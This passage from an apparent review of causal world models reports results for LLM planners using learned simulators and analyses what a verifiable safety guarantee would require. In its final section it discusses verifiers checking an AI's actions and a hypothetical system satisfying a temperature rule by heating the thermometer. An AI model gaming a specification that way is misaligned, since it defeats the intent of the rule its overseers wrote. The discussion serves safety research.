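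The tests used four simulated domains. In one, three bodies attract each other by gravity. The researchers changed a variable, such as the position of one body, and ran the simulator again. The model then had to pick the true result from a set of candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices for these counterfactual tests and for ordinary forecasts ten steps ahead, averaged here over the eight designs.

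| Domain | Counterfactual, without layer | Counterfactual, with layer | Designs improved on counterfactuals | Ten-step forecast, without layer | Ten-step forecast, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies | 12.4 | 23.7 | 7 of 8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 28.3 | 5 of 8 | 87.2 | 71.1 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3 | 48.2 | 4 of 8 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8 | 26.9 | 5 of 8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

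The average gain is large only for the three bodies, where two designs improved from about 11% to 41%. In the other domains, the averages improved slightly, but ten of the 24 designs got worse, and long forecasts in the chemistry domain got much worse. Ding and colleagues advise choosing the layer case by case.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the causal layer. For one design in the three-body domain, the paper reports tests that removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method scored 31% on counterfactuals, compared with 11.5% for the original world model. Without the causal branch, the score was still 27.7%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the rest of the training procedure. The same design with the causal layer scored only 15% in the main results, and the paper does not reconcile this with the 31%. Each comparison also used a single random seed,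 which is a serious weakness given how much reruns of the original CausalVAE differed.

Where the simulator's true state was available, training used it to tie the learned coordinates to known variables. The paper's theorem about recovering the causal graph depends on this. The experiment therefore tests adding causal structure with the help of labels, and provides little evidence about variables that a system has to find without them.

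### A language model with a learned simulator

Better predictions help a planner only if it can act on them. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) connected a language model to a simulator learned with BISCUIT, the method that recovers variables from a record of a robot's actions. The simulator received an image of the current situation and an action described in words, and predicted the next latent state. Another component, which needed a small set of images labelled with the true variables, turned this state into a sentence such as "the blue car is at (2,3)".

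The language model, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, proposed actions, used the simulator to predict the resulting states, and evaluated those states. A search procedure explored several sequences of actions before choosing a plan. In the baseline, the same language model predicted the next states itself, with a description of the environment and two relevant examples in its prompt. The two environments were a simulated kitchen and an eight-by-eight grid with vehicles and traffic lights.

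| Environment and number of steps | Correct predictions, simulator | Correct predictions, language model | Successful plans, with simulator | Successful plans, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 2 | 68% | 29% | 58% | 25% |
| Kitchen, 4 | 63% | 11% | 44% | 11% |
| Grid, 2 | 92% | 22% | 95% | 20% |
| Grid, 4 | 83% | 9% | 73% | 11% |
| Grid, 6 | 80% | 5% | 46% | 8% |
| Grid, 8 | 76% | 0.5% | 42% | 6% |

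Small errors matter more over long plans. The simulator predicted a single step in the grid correctly 95% of the time, and the language model 39%. If the errors at each step were independent, the simulator would predict eight steps in a row correctly about 69% of the time, and the language model about 0.05%.

In the kitchen, the simulator was worse than the language model at predicting the result of picking something up. It was correct in only 43% of cases, compared with 69% for the language model, though it was correct in 96% of cases when predicting the result of switching something on or off. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest that it did worse because their model treats an object's three coordinates as independent, and because it records only whether an interaction happened, since BISCUIT allows each variable just two mechanisms.

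These results are good evidence that an accurate simulator helps a language model plan. They are weaker evidence for causal recovery, because the simulator had learned from up to a million images of the environment, whereas the baseline had only a description and two examples. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary world model trained on the same images. The tests also used the environments from training, so they did not show whether the planner would still work if a mechanism changed. A-JEPA's transfer to unseen robots did involve new conditions, but that test measured prediction rather than task success.

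### When a correct graph is not enough

Song and Cai compared language agents that use several kinds of world model, including some without causal structure. Their agents work through separate modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. The method is given the modules and their states, and has to find how an action in one module affects another. It builds a graph from responses that repeatedly follow an action, then uses the graph to predict consequences and to check whether a proposed action's prerequisites are met.

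| World model | Household tasks | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Learned from sequences, no causal graph | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Full causal method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

The full method succeeded most often in all three settings. But an agent given the true graph completed only one more of the 134 household tasks than an agent with no world model, and in the airline setting it did worse than one with the non-causal model. The way information was presented to the agent had a large effect. In one diagnostic test on the service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised success with the same true graph from 45% to 75%. Song and Cai present most of these figures as diagnostic comparisons, so small differences between methods mean little.

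Their theory gives another reason a correct graph can fail to help. A causal model avoids the error due to hidden common causes, but its learned mechanisms are imperfect and their errors spread along the arrows. It is guaranteed to do better only if the avoided error is larger than the added error. In the cold-front example, the avoided squared error is 4. Suppose each learned mechanism has a squared error of 0.5 and passes its whole error on to the outcome. With two such mechanisms, the combined squared error is at most 0.5 × 2² = 2, so the causal model is certain to do better. With three, it may reach 0.5 × 3² = 4.5, so the advantage is no longer guaranteed.

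Finding the graph also takes trials. If each trial reveals a real dependency with probability 0.1, finding all ten dependencies in a system with 95% certainty takes about 53 trials of each one. The theorem limits only the chance of missing arrows. The rule it applies to keeps an arrow after a single apparent response, so more trials could also add false arrows.

A planner in a changed environment has to work out which mechanism has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) treats the change as something the agent is uncertain about. Suppose a delivery rover assigns equal probability to normal and icy ground, and braking works 90% of the time on normal ground and 30% on ice. After one failed braking attempt, the probability of ice is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5%. The rover can plan with this updated belief before learning a new model.

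Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, even with this extra uncertainty, the best expected return is a piecewise linear and convex function of the agent's belief, a property that standard planning algorithms rely on. This is because the expected return of any fixed plan is an average over the possible states and changes, weighted by the belief, and the best return is the maximum of several such linear functions. The result is theoretical, and the agent must already know the causal variables and the range of possible changes. Even then, it may not be able to tell which change has occurred. For example, if a fair coin starts to land heads three quarters of the time, someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails.

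### What a safety guarantee would need

Assurance requires more than better average performance. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a safety guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can check. The guarantee is always relative to the world model, so that model's quality matters a great deal.

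People can examine the mechanisms of a learned causal model one at a time, comparing each with scientific knowledge or testing it by experiment, whereas a black-box simulator may have no separate mechanisms to examine. If an experiment contradicts one mechanism, engineers may be able to replace it and keep the others. Both advantages require people to know what the variables mean, which identifiability does not establish.

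If the model's errors have a known limit, so do the errors in the guarantee. Suppose the verifier shows that, according to the model, a 100-step plan leads to harm with a probability of at most 0.001, and that at every step the model's probability for any event is within 0.0001 of the true one. The true probability of harm is then at most 0.001 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.011. The model's error contributes 0.01 of this bound, so a guarantee for long plans needs very accurate predictions at every step.

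The limit must also hold for the actions the planner will choose. A low average error on recorded data is not enough, because a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find plans whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 units better than it is. None of the theorems on recovering latent variables gives the worst-case limit a verifier needs for raw images.

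A perfect world model would not determine what the system tries to achieve. Two planners can use the same accurate model of the heated room, one to keep the occupant comfortable and the other to run up the heating bill. Improving the model would make both more effective. Richens and Everitt's result that a causal model is enough to find good policies holds for any utility function, including a harmful one.

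The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues does not depend on the system having good goals. If a verifier checks every action before it takes effect, and the world model and specification are right, the system's aims matter much less. The hard part is then writing a correct specification. Causal variables could help people do this by letting them distinguish the state of the world from a sensor reading. For example, a rule about the room's temperature, rather than the thermometer's reading, would not let the system comply by heating the thermometer.

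But a specification can refer only to what the model contains, so if a window stayed shut throughout the recordings, nobody could use the learned model to write a rule about it.
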